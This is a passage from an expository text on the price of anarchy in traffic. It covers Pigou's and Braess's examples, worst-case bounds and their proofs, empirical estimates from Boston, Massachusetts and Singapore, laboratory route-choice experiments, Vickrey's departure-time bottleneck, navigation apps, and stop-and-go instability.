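The gap comes from an externality. Suppose there are 100 drivers, and each car on the narrow road adds 36 seconds to the trip there. If all 100 use it, a driver who moved to the wide road would still need an hour, but the other 99 would each save 36 seconds, or about 59 minutes in total. He gains nothing from moving, so he stays. With 50 drivers on the narrow road, moving one more would lengthen that driver's trip by 30 minutes and save the others about 29 minutes in total, so the planner stops there.

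If travelling along a road takes time *c*(*x*) when its load is *x*, one more driver adds about *c*(*x*) + *x* · *c*′(*x*) to the total travel time. The first term is the driver's own travel time, and the second is the delay the driver causes everyone else on the road. Drivers compare roads by the first term alone. If they compared them by the sum of both terms, their equilibrium would minimise total travel time.

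### Why the loss cannot exceed a third when delays are linear

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that if every road has a linear delay, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, so no such network has a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's example. *When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) states that this bound holds whatever the shape of the network and however many origins and destinations it has. A linear delay has the form *ax* + *b*, where *b* is fixed and *ax* grows in proportion to traffic. The theorem also assumes very many drivers, each too small to affect the delays alone.

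A short proof compares the load *x_e* on each road *e* at equilibrium with its load *y_e* at the optimum. The total travel times are *C*(*x*) at equilibrium and *C*(*y*) at the optimum.

1. At equilibrium, every driver is already on a quickest route. If the delays were frozen at their equilibrium values and the drivers moved to the planner's routes, the total time could not fall. So *C*(*x*) ≤ Σ *y_e* · *c_e*(*x_e*).
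2. The right-hand side differs from *C*(*y*) only because it uses the frozen delays. On each road the difference is *y_e* · (*c_e*(*x_e*) − *c_e*(*y_e*)), which for a linear delay equals *a_e* · *y_e* · (*x_e* − *y_e*).
3. The product *y*(*x* − *y*) is never more than *x*²/4, its value when *y* is half of *x*. The difference on each road is therefore at most *a_e* · *x_e*²/4, which is at most a quarter of the time drivers spend on that road at equilibrium.
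4. Adding up the roads gives *C*(*x*) ≤ *C*(*y*) + *C*(*x*)/4, and hence *C*(*x*) ≤ (4/3) · *C*(*y*).

No step of the proof depends on the network's layout, so a city with thousands of junctions has the same limit as two parallel roads. In Pigou's example every inequality in the proof holds with equality, so the limit of 4/3 cannot be lowered. The network behind Braess's paradox, in which an added road slows everyone down, also reaches this limit.

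### When there are only a few users

Road traffic is an example of a congestion game, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005) that the limit on the price of anarchy rises from 4/3 to 5/2 when there are finitely many equal users and delays are linear.

An example with three lorries and six bridges reaches it. Each lorry has two possible routes, and crossing a bridge takes as many minutes as there are lorries using it.

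| Lorry | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bridges 1 and 4 | Bridges 2, 5 and 6 |
| B | Bridges 2 and 5 | Bridges 3, 4 and 6 |
| C | Bridges 3 and 6 | Bridges 1, 4 and 5 |

If all three take their short routes, no bridge carries more than one lorry, and each trip takes 2 minutes. If all three take their long routes, each lorry has one bridge to itself and shares two others, so its trip takes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. If A alone switched to its short route, it would share bridge 1 with C and bridge 4 with both B and C, so its trip would still take 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 15 minutes, compared with 6 on the short routes.

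A lorry is large enough to slow the route it moves to, and this keeps the bad arrangement in place. If a stream of small cars replaced each lorry, a single car that switched would need only 3 minutes, so the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. Taking the short routes is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability here is 1 and the loss is a coordination failure.

Both limits can be derived from Roughgarden's definition of a "smooth" game, which Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) set out in *D3C*. For any two joint choices *s* and *t*, each agent would incur some cost if it alone switched from its part in *t* to its part in *s*. The game is smooth if the sum of these costs is never more than *λC*(*s*) + *μC*(*t*), for fixed numbers *λ* > 0 and *μ* < 1. When *t* is an equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching, so *C*(*t*) is at most this sum, and therefore *C*(*t*) / *C*(*s*)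 ≤ *λ* / (1 − *μ*). The proof for small drivers amounts to *λ* = 1 and *μ* = 1/4, which gives 4/3. For finitely many equal users, *λ* = 5/3 and *μ* = 1/3 give 5/2. Such bounds are useful because, as Gemp and colleagues point out, computing the exact ratio is intractable for games in general.

### Steeper delay curves

The limit of 4/3 depends on linear delays, but delays on real roads are not linear. A half-empty road is about as fast as an empty one, while a nearly full road slows sharply when a few more cars join. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes *x^d* hours instead of *x*. At equilibrium, all the drivers still use it and still need an hour, but the planner can now reduce the average travel time much further.

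| Power *d* | Best share on the narrow road | Best average trip | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 37 minutes | 1.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 28 minutes | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 17 minutes | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 3 minutes | 18.3 |

In the last row, sending fewer than 5% of drivers to the wide road cuts everyone else's trip from an hour to 36 seconds. The drivers who take the wide road gain nothing by it, so at equilibrium nobody does. With a steeper curve, sending even fewer drivers there would save the others almost the whole hour, so no fixed number bounds the ratio for all curves. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues report that the worst case for polynomial delays grows in proportion to *d*/log *d*.

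Traffic engineers often model travel time as growing with the fourth power of traffic volume, for which the worst-case price of anarchy is about 2.15, compared with 4/3 when delays grow linearly. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) calculated in *Routing Games in the Wild* that Singapore would lose about 730,000 more working hours a day if its ratio rose from 4/3 to 2.15.

### Estimates from real roads

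These limits describe the worst network anyone could design. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, asked how bad real street plans are. They took the main roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps. The Boston network, for example, had 88 junctions and 246 one-way links. They gave each link the travel time

(length / speed limit) · [1 + 0.2 · (flow / capacity)^10],

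with a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane. A road at capacity is then 20 per cent slower than an empty one, and a road a fifth above capacity takes more than twice as long as an empty one. They then computed the equilibrium and the optimum for cars going from Harvard Square to Boston Common.

The ratio reached 1.30 in Boston at 10,000 vehicles per hour. For one trip across London it rose to 1.24, and for one across New York to 1.28, at 12,000 vehicles per hour. Youn and colleagues describe the Boston figure as drivers wasting 30 per cent of their travel time, but a trip that takes 1.30 times as long as necessary wastes 23 per cent of it. All three figures are far below 3.5, the worst case when travel time depends on the tenth power of traffic. They are peak values from simulations in which every car has the same origin and destination and every driver finds the quickest route.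 They show how much drivers could lose on these streets, and actual losses may differ.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, estimated the price of anarchy from measured traffic. Their data gave the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012. They converted speeds into flows, estimated how many drivers wanted to travel between each pair of places, and looked for the delay curve under which the observed flows came closest to an equilibrium. They then used that curve to calculate the optimum. For the evening peak in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, the largest with 258 links. On the middle-sized network, the daily values ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2.

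An average of 1.5 would mean that better routing could save a third of all travel time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their figures are estimates, since both the demand and the conversion from speed to flow are approximate. The method also assumes that the observed traffic was at equilibrium. If it was not, some of the measured loss has another cause. The middle-sized network is part of the largest one, yet their daily values showed no obvious correlation, which makes the values for single days hard to trust.

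In Singapore, nearly 16,000 school pupils carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. For the morning trip to school, Monnot and colleagues divided the actual travel time by the time each pupil would have needed with no one else on the network. The result was 1.34. The price of anarchy must be lower than this figure, because even a planner cannot make trips faster than on an empty network. An earlier paper from the same researchers, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), had put the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22.

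The upper bound from Singapore needs fewer assumptions than the estimate from Massachusetts, and it is probably the better guide to the loss from route choice on an ordinary morning. But it covers only school trips, and more than half of the pupils used public transport. The loss may also differ between the two places.

### Light and heavy traffic

A network's price of anarchy changes with the amount of traffic. Youn and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pigou's example. A bridge takes *f* minutes to cross when *f* cars per minute use it, and a long motorway always takes 10 minutes. The table shows what happens as traffic grows.

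| Cars per minute | Average trip at equilibrium | Best possible average | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 1.33 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 8.75 minutes | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 9.75 minutes | 1.03 |

When traffic is at most five cars per minute, everyone should take the bridge, and everyone does. Above ten cars per minute, every additional car takes the motorway in both arrangements. Crowding on the bridge still wastes a total of 25 minutes for each minute's worth of traffic, but this loss becomes a smaller share of total travel time as traffic grows.

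Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic on every network with polynomial delays. In very light traffic, trips take about as long as on empty roads, so each driver takes the shortest route and hardly delays anyone. In very heavy traffic, the fixed part of each delay no longer matters. If delay then grows with the fourth power of traffic on every road, each driver causes others four times the delay he suffers himself, so the quickest route for him is also the one that delays others least. If delay rises more steeply on some roads than on others, as in the example with the bridge, almost all the extra traffic ends up on the roads where it rises less steeply, whether drivers choose their own routes or are routed to minimise total delay.

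This is compatible with the upper limit of 4/3. For any given volume of traffic, some network with linear delays reaches 4/3, but no single network stays there as its traffic grows. The result depends on well-behaved delay curves. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues constructed three parallel roads whose delays keep wavering around a power of the traffic, at both low and high volumes. The ratio there keeps rising and falling without ever coming down to 1.

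They also calculated the ratio for Sioux Falls, a standard test network in traffic research, with 528 origin-destination pairs. It was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. At the city's median volume, about 360,000 trips per hour, it had risen, peaked and fallen back to about 1.005, a loss of half a per cent. In this model, at least, typical traffic is already heavy enough that a planner could improve little on drivers' own choices.

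The loss is concentrated in between, where it changes unevenly. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, studied how the ratio changes when the demand for each trip can vary separately. The ratio has kinks at the boundaries where drivers, or the planner, start or stop using a route. For linear delays, they proved that the ratio is highest at one of these boundaries and not between two of them. In the example with the bridge, the boundaries are at 5 cars per minute, where the planner begins to use the motorway, and at 10, where the drivers do. They also proved that the drivers' boundaries are at twice the demand of the planner's on every network with linear delays.

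### What a low ratio can hide

A town with only one road has a price of anarchy of 1, however long the queue, because there is only one way to route the traffic. Monnot and colleagues make the same criticism for larger networks, where even a deadlocked city can have the best possible value of 1. An authority that judged its roads by this ratio alone could record an improvement as more cars arrived. Partly for this reason, they proposed a measure called the "stress of catastrophe", which is actual travel time divided by travel time on an empty network.

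The problem arises because the calculation usually treats the number of trips as fixed. Suppose Pigou's narrow road is the only one, drivers can stay at home, and the trip is worth one hour of each driver's time. More drivers set out as long as the road takes less than an hour, until they all travel, each spends an hour on the road, and nobody is better off than at home. If half of them stayed at home, the other half would arrive in 30 minutes and each be half an hour better off. The externality is the same as before, except that staying at home replaces the wide road, but the price of anarchy is 1 when the number of trips is fixed.

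The ratio can also change while the drivers' choices stay the same. If everyone in Pigou's example must first spend an hour on an access road, the averages become 2 hours and 1¾ hours, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, although drivers still waste an average of 15 minutes each. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, therefore compare savings instead of costs, measured from the cost at which a traveller would give up the trip. If that limit is two hours in the original example, drivers save one hour each at equilibrium and an average of 1¼ hours in the optimum, a ratio of 1.25. An access road that adds an hour to both the trip and the limit leaves this ratio unchanged. However, this method requires specifying each traveller's limit, and the ratio depends on it. With a limit of 1¼ hours, the ratio in the original example is 2.

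Total travel time also doesn't show how that time is divided among drivers. In Pigou's optimum, half the drivers need 30 minutes and half need an hour. No one is worse off than at equilibrium, but the drivers on the wide road may well find the split unfair. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes rotating drivers between the routes from day to day, much as the pairs in the laboratory learned to take turns.

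One could judge the network by its longest trip instead. By that measure Pigou's equilibrium is no worse than the optimum, because the longest trip takes an hour in both. On other networks the loss can be far greater than the usual ratio suggests. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reports a proof that a ratio based on the longest trip has no upper limit, even with linear delays. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) finds that when demand is uncertain, self-interested routing can even have lower worst-case congestion than the system optimum.

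Finally, the price of anarchy applies only to equilibria. For the 100 drivers who all switched roads every morning, it was 1 because their equilibrium was also the optimum, but they never reached it and so wasted time. Bounds from the smooth-game method extend to some learning agents that never settle, but only if their average results are good enough, which these drivers' were not. Whether real commuters settle has to be observed. In Singapore, about 94 per cent of the pupils who kept to one means of transport also took the same route every day. Their routes were not always the best available. On trips averaging 29 minutes, pupils who were not the fastest in their group took about 6 minutes longer than a schoolmate who had left the same neighbourhood at about the same time.

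## Traffic jams caused by choices of route and departure time

Drivers on crowded roads choose a route and a departure time, and both choices affect other drivers' trips. Traffic researchers have a standard model for each choice. In both models, every driver makes the best choice available to them, but traffic can still be much slower than it needs to be.

### Wardrop's principle

In 1952 the English mathematician John Glen Wardrop described how traffic should divide between routes once drivers know the roads. All routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium among very many drivers, none of whom can change the travel times alone.

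Suppose 2,500 drivers travel between two towns. The motorway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The old road takes 30 minutes plus one minute for every 200 cars, and a lane over the hills always takes 45 minutes. In equilibrium, 1,500 drivers take the motorway and 1,000 take the old road. Both routes take 35 minutes, and the lane stays empty. If the motorway were quicker, drivers would switch to it from the old road until the two times were equal.

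Wardrop's second principle describes the division of drivers that minimises the average travel time. Here, that division would move about 330 drivers from the motorway to the old road and shorten the average trip by 40 seconds. Self-interested route choice therefore causes a small loss, of the same kind as with Pigou's two roads. In other networks, it can cancel out the benefit of a new road and even make every trip longer.

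### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this effect in 1968. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* cars use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes.

| Stretch | Travel time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | *T*/100 |
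| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | *T*/100 |

The routes are equally good, so 2,000 drivers take each one and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. This is also the best possible division.

Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it goes from Start to A, across to B and on to End. His trip takes 20 + 20.01 minutes, so he saves almost 25 minutes, and others follow him. Once all 4,000 use the link, both narrow stretches carry every car and take 40 minutes each. The trip now lasts 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened.

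No driver can gain by going back to an old route. A driver who takes either wide stretch, from A to End or from Start to B, spends 45 minutes on it and 40 on a narrow stretch, for a total of 85 minutes. A narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes in this example, so it is faster than the wide alternative whatever the other drivers do. As in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ends up worse off when each person makes the better choice for himself.

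The link could shorten the average trip slightly if only some drivers used it. The first driver to take it saves 25 minutes and delays the 2,000 drivers already on the stretch from B to End by 0.6 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total. A planner would let 500 drivers use the link, and the average trip would then take 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would get to work in 45 minutes while the others needed 67.5, and nothing would stop the others from taking the link too.

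Drivers don't have to foresee any of this to end up in the bad equilibrium. Suppose that they reconsider their routes one at a time, and let *n_e* be the number of cars on road *e* and *c_e*(*k*) the travel time there with *k* cars. Consider the quantity

Φ = Σ [*c_e*(1) + *c_e*(2) + … + *c_e*(*n_e*)],

where the sum runs over all roads. When one driver changes route, Φ changes by exactly as much as his own travel time. Every switch that saves him time therefore lowers Φ. Since there are only finitely many ways to distribute the cars, the switching has to stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. In Braess's network, Φ falls from 220,020 to 160,040 minutes as drivers move to the link. Their total travel time rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes.

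Whether the link does harm depends on the number of drivers.

| Drivers | Trip without the link | Trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4,000 | 65 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 6,000 | 75 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9,000 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the link helps everyone. Above 4,500, the narrow stretches are so crowded that some drivers return to the wide ones, and from 9,000 on, nobody gains by using the link. The paradox therefore occurs only between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, so a link that slows traffic at eight in the morning may speed it up at noon, when fewer people drive.

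### Laboratory tests

Braess's argument depends on drivers finding the equilibrium and staying there even though they can see that it hurts them. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested whether people do this, using paid volunteers, in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the first of those experiments and reports a repeat of it in Japan.

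In the original experiment, six groups of 18 American students chose routes for 40 rounds with the link and 40 rounds without it. Each narrow stretch cost a player 10 points for every player on it, and each wide stretch cost 210 points. In equilibrium without the link, nine players take each route and pay 300 points each. With the link, all 18 use it and pay 360, and a player who left it would pay 390. Players received 420 points per round and kept what they did not spend, so the link reduced equilibrium earnings from 120 points to 60. By the 40th round with the link, all the players in all six groups were using it, and the order in which a group played the two networks made no difference.

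Twelve groups of 20 students in Hong Kong played only the version with the link, and they also converged on it. They would have doubled their earnings, from 90 points to 180, by splitting evenly between the two old routes.

The Japanese experiment, with eight groups of 18, also recorded whether players wanted the link. After 40 rounds without it, 83 of the 144 players said they would rather play the next rounds with it. After 40 rounds with it, only 10 still preferred it. All 144 earned less with the link than without it. Some groups had paid a fee towards the link or believed they had voted for it, which may have affected their answers. But in the groups without a fee or a binding vote, the number in favour also fell, from 20 to one.

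Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, made the game harder for players to figure out. Their basic network had four routes, and two free links added two more. In equilibrium, the links raise each player's cost from 190 to 240 points and halve earnings from 100 to 50. Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without, so they could not have learned to avoid the links by playing on the basic network first. In the last ten rounds with the links, an average of 15 or 16 players in each group used the new routes.

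Half of the groups saw everyone's routes and payoffs after each round, while players in the other groups learned only their own payoff and how many players had taken the same route. The players with less information earned 11 per cent more on the network with the links, partly because they were slower to reach the bad equilibrium. This happened even though full information could have helped the other players to cooperate by showing them who was holding back. In the experiments by Helbing and his colleagues, pairs and some groups of four had learned to take turns, but the groups of 18 here evidently found no similar arrangement.

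These experiments make the loss look larger than it would on a road. A 26 per cent rise in cost halves a player's earnings only because the experimenters subtracted the cost from a fixed sum. Still, the result held in three countries and is good evidence that people reach the bad equilibrium when a network has a structure that allows it, though real networks may not have that structure.

### Roads that cities closed

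If adding a road can slow traffic, closing one can speed it up, and three cities are common examples. In Stuttgart, major road improvements in the late 1960s reportedly failed to help until the city closed part of a new road. In New York, the transport commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected chaos did not occur. In Seoul, traffic around the city reportedly sped up after the Cheonggye Expressway was removed to restore the stream beneath it.

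There is little evidence for the Stuttgart case. Gisches and Rapoport trace it to a 1970 article by Murchland, who was repeating a remark by his colleague Knödel that the road improvements had not brought the expected benefits. Road improvements can fall short for many reasons, and the remark included no comparison of travel times for the same amount of traffic.

The evidence from New York covers a single day, Earth Day 1990. It was a Sunday, when fewer people travel to work, and drivers had warning of the closure, so many may have stayed away or taken the subway. Traffic was reportedly lighter than people feared, but this doesn't show that it was lighter than it would have been with the street open.

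Seoul is the most substantial case because the change was permanent, but over months or years people can also change how they travel, where they shop and even where they work. Braess's paradox concerns the same drivers making the same trips by other routes. If some of them stop driving, the remaining traffic can speed up without any paradox. After a fire destroyed a bridge in the French city of Rouen in 2012, traffic on the other bridges increased over the next two years, but the total number of cars crossing the river fell.

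The same confusion occurs when cities build roads. The transport consultancy Veitch Lister argues in *Braess's paradox and generated traffic* that the paradox should not be used to explain induced demand, the extra traffic that new roads attract. New capacity draws drivers back into the rush hour, brings in through traffic from further away, and persuades people to leave the bus or visit more distant places. None of this happens in Braess's example, where the number of trips is fixed. A convincing real-world case of the paradox would therefore need counts of trips as well as travel times on all the affected routes, before and after the change.

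Gisches and Rapoport call the field evidence "mostly anecdotal", which fairly describes these three cases. Theory suggests that the paradox may be common. They report that Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that a very large random network with linear delays almost certainly contains routes whose removal would shorten travel times. But even if a city has such a road, it may close a different one. In simulations based on real street plans, Youn, Jeong and Gastner identified particular roads in Boston, London and New York whose closure would reduce travel times. These simulations assume that drivers settle into equilibrium, so a city could use them to choose which closure to try but would still need to test it on real traffic.

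### Choosing when to leave

A commuter who has only one road can still choose when to leave. The economist William Vickrey modelled this choice in 1969 with a single bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets through a fixed number of cars per hour. A queue forms when cars arrive faster than that. Drivers dislike both queueing and getting to work too early or too late, so each trades time in the queue against arriving at a better time.

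*Stable day-to-day dynamics for departure time choice* (2018) defines equilibrium much as Wardrop did for routes. At equilibrium, all departure times in use have the same total cost, and no unused departure time has a lower one.

Suppose 6,000 commuters want to be at work by 9:00 and have to cross a bridge with a capacity of 3,000 cars an hour. Each hour in the queue costs a commuter $12, each hour early $6 and each hour late $24. Earliness therefore costs half as much as queueing and lateness twice as much, which are the usual ratios according to *Stable day-to-day dynamics for departure time choice*. For simplicity, the rest of the trip takes no time. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) also leaves this time out, because it is the same for everyone.

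The bridge needs two hours to let everyone across. The first driver and the last meet no queue, so their only cost is being early or late. If the first is *a* hours early and the last is *b* hours late, then

6*a* = 24*b* and *a* + *b* = 2.

This gives *a* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.4, so the rush lasts from 7:24 to 9:24 and each of the two drivers has a cost of $9.60. In equilibrium everyone else must have the same cost, which determines how long the queue is at each moment.

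| Leaves home | Gets to work | Time in the queue | Cost of queueing | Cost of being early or late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 7:24 | none | $0 | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| 7:48 | 8:12 | 24 minutes | $4.80 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| 8:12 | 9:00 | 48 minutes | $9.60 | $0 | $9.60 |
| 8:48 | 9:12 | 24 minutes | $4.80 | $4.80 | $9.60 |
| 9:24 | 9:24 | none | $0 | $9.60 | $9.60 |

The queue has this length if commuters leave at a rate of 6,000 an hour until 8:12 and 1,000 an hour after that. At 8:12, 4,800 of them have left home and 2,400 have crossed, so 2,400 cars are waiting, and they will take 48 minutes to cross.

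No commuter can gain by leaving at another time. Between 7:24 and 9:24, changing his departure time only trades queueing for earliness or lateness of the same value. Outside that period he avoids the queue, but he arrives so early or so late that his total cost is higher. Leaving at 7:00 makes him two hours early and leaving at 9:30 makes him half an hour late, and either costs him $12.

The total cost is 6,000 × $9.60 = $57,600. Commuters spend an average of 24 minutes in the queue, which costs them a combined $28,800. This half of the total is wasted, because if they left home at an even rate of 3,000 an hour from 7:24 to 9:24, they would cross the bridge in the same order and get to work at the same times without queueing. The first and last commuters would be no worse off, and everyone in between would gain. The total cost would halve, so the price of anarchy is 2.

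The even rate is not an equilibrium. A commuter who reached work at exactly 9:00 without queueing would bear no cost, so everyone else would try to leave at about the same time, and the queue would return. Time spent queueing offsets the advantage of a convenient arrival time, but nobody gains from that lost time. Economists have therefore proposed replacing the queue with a congestion charge, which would offset the same advantage while raising revenue. Because the queue has only to offset this advantage, if an hour in it cost $24 instead of $12, commuters would queue half as long and still bear $9.60 each.

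The model requires that people dislike an hour of queueing more than arriving at work an hour early. Otherwise, waiting on the bridge would be no worse than waiting at work, and people would join the queue in ever larger numbers at the start of the rush.

### Navigation apps and shared information

Before navigation apps, most drivers kept to main roads because they knew few others. *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help* (Brasuell, 2018) summarises an argument by the journalist Alexis Madrigal that apps removed this limit on drivers' selfishness and spread congestion from main roads across the street grid. Residents of the side streets then bear noise and danger that drivers' travel times do not reflect.

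Apps can also slow drivers down. Suppose Braess's link has always existed as an unmarked back street that only drivers with an app know about. These drivers always take it, and the others split evenly between the two old routes.

| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without the app | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 500 | 45 minutes | 67.5 minutes | 64.7 minutes |
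| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 2,500 | 65 minutes | 77.5 minutes | 69.7 minutes |
| 4,000 | 80 minutes | – | 80 minutes |

When few drivers use an app, it helps them at the expense of other drivers. When more than 2,500 drivers use it, even the users' trips take longer than they did before anyone had the app. But each driver still does better with the app than without it, so nobody has a reason to delete it.

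Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) proved in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that the layout of a road network determines whether drivers who learn of additional routes can end up worse off. They cannot if the network consists of one or more sections in a row, and within each section every route includes at least one road that no other route uses, as with a motorway and a separate parallel road. In every other network, some combination of delays makes the new knowledge harmful. Braess's network is one of these. The theorem treats every road as two-way, so the network has a fourth route, from Start to B, across the link to A and on to End, and none of the four routes has a road to itself. Most cities have far more complicated layouts, so harm is possible almost everywhere, but the theorem does not show how often real delays produce it.

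Apps also report delays as they happen, which can be harmful in another way. If every driver hears that the ring road is blocked, they may all turn onto the same side road. The effect depends on how likely such incidents are, how many drivers hear of them and how accurate the reports are. *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Routing Games* (2016) models all three together.

Experiments with information during the trip have given mixed results. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) used a network in which theory predicts that such information will increase total travel costs. Twelve groups of 12 people chose routes with and without the information, and the predicted increase appeared in 11 of the groups. *Route vs. segment* (Mak, Gisches and Rapoport, 2014) compared players who committed to a whole route at the start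 with players who chose at each junction after seeing the traffic. In the network it used, both sets of players quickly reached the equilibrium. The two results are compatible, because the 2017 network was designed to make information harmful.

Drivers may also need time to learn how to use information. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2026), Noussair and Qiao report a laboratory experiment in which all, some or none of the players in a group could see past congestion on the routes. Informing everyone made the outcome less efficient at first. After players had adjusted, groups with some or all players informed did better than groups with none. A short trial of a new traffic service could therefore give the wrong idea of its long-run effect.

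People also seem fairly good at not all reacting in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 12 groups of 20 people choose between two identical roads, on which a trip took 60 minutes if the group split evenly and up to 100 if everyone chose the same one. Half of the groups saw the previous day's travel times. The other half received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded, with a warning that many drivers might follow the tip. The groups stayed close to an even split with either message. The same messages had very different effects on language models that played as commuters.

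This recent evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can give one group information and withhold it from another. That is harder to do in a city, where drivers with and without an app share the same roads and affect each other's trips. The experiments suggest that the network's layout matters more than whether all drivers receive the same report. On two parallel roads, people adjust, but in a Braess network better information can lead them to the bad equilibrium sooner.

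### Whether these jams meet the definition

Both Braess's network and Vickrey's bottleneck satisfy the four conditions of non-cooperative emergence. Each driver minimises his own travel time or cost, and none wants the queue. Together, drivers could do better by ignoring the link in Braess's network or leaving home at an even rate in Vickrey's bottleneck. Drivers in both models already know the delays, so this comparison doesn't require an all-knowing planner.

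Self-interest causes these losses, since drivers who cared about everyone's total time and costs would choose differently. When all 4,000 drivers use Braess's link, one who returns to an old route lengthens his own trip by 5 minutes but saves the others a total of 40 minutes, so a considerate driver would go back. At the bottleneck, a commuter who leaves at 9:24 instead of 8:12 still bears a cost of $9.60. However, the 1,200 people who were behind him each move up one place and get to work 1.2 seconds sooner, which is worth about $14 to them in total, so a considerate commuter would leave later. Even without a conflict of interest, commuters would still have to coordinate which of them should leave when.

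The loss is an equilibrium loss only if drivers choose as the models assume. In laboratory experiments they do so approximately, and more closely as a group than as individuals. Helbing and colleagues summarise experiments by Schreckenberg, Selten and others in which the numbers on each route kept fluctuating around the Wardrop equilibrium. About 44 per cent of the players responded directly to the previous day's outcome and 14 per cent did the opposite. Others ignored it, and they had the shortest trips on average. These differences help the group by preventing everyone from leaving a crowded road at once. In the experiment by Gisches and Rapoport, one player took the same route in all 60 rounds on each network while others in the same group switched almost every round, yet the group's division between routes was close to the equilibrium.

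Real drivers fit the model less well. The Singapore pupils mostly kept to one route, as they would in equilibrium, but it was often not the quickest. Part of the time lost on real roads is therefore lost because drivers are not in equilibrium, and better information might reduce it. Vickrey's model also assumes that commuters know exactly how long the queue will be, but accidents and bad weather make real queues hard to predict. *Study on departure time choice behavior in commute problem* (2020) describes models in which commuters dislike unpredictable travel times as well as long ones. Such commuters may leave earlier than Vickrey's would, in case of delays.

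Drivers' mistakes can reduce the collective loss. In an ordinary network, a driver who misses the quickest route usually wastes time, but in Braess's network he spares the others some delay. With the added links, the less informed players in Gisches and Rapoport's experiment earned about 63 points per round, compared with 50 in equilibrium, because some of them kept using the old routes.

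## Jams that form without a choice of route: stop-and-go traffic and crowded exits

Traffic can also jam when drivers are all on the same road and can no longer choose a route or departure time. They choose only their speed, their lane and how closely they follow the car in front. Similarly, people leaving a building choose how hard to press towards the door. Self-interest is harder to blame for these jams, because well-meaning people who react slowly can cause them too.

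### How a small slowdown becomes a jam

Suppose a driver on a busy motorway briefly slows from 60 to 57 km/h. The driver behind takes a moment to react and gets too close, so he has to slow to below 57 to get his distance back. The third driver also reacts late, but to a sharper slowdown, so he brakes harder still. Eventually a car further back has to stop, and a jam forms behind it. Cars then leave the front of the jam one by one while others join at the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

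Not every slowdown grows like this. Researchers such as Orosz, Wilson and Stépán, in *Traffic jams*, therefore ask when steady traffic is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. In one of the simplest models, every driver tries to stay *g* seconds behind the car in front and takes roughly *τ* seconds to adjust his speed. If his speed is *v* and his distance to the car in front is *d* (not counting the space he would leave at a standstill), his acceleration is

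(*d*/*g* − *v*) / *τ*.

The driver accelerates if his speed is below *d*/*g*, the speed at which he would cover the distance *d* in *g* seconds, and brakes if it is above. Slowdowns die out along the line of cars if *τ* is at most half of *g*. Otherwise they can grow by a factor of up to (*τ*/*g*) / √(*τ*/*g* − ¼) per car. The table shows this maximum growth for drivers who need one second to adjust.

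| Gap to the car in front | Growth per car | Size of a 3 km/h slowdown ten cars back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | none | at most 3 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 3% | 4 km/h |
| 1 second | 15% | 13 km/h |
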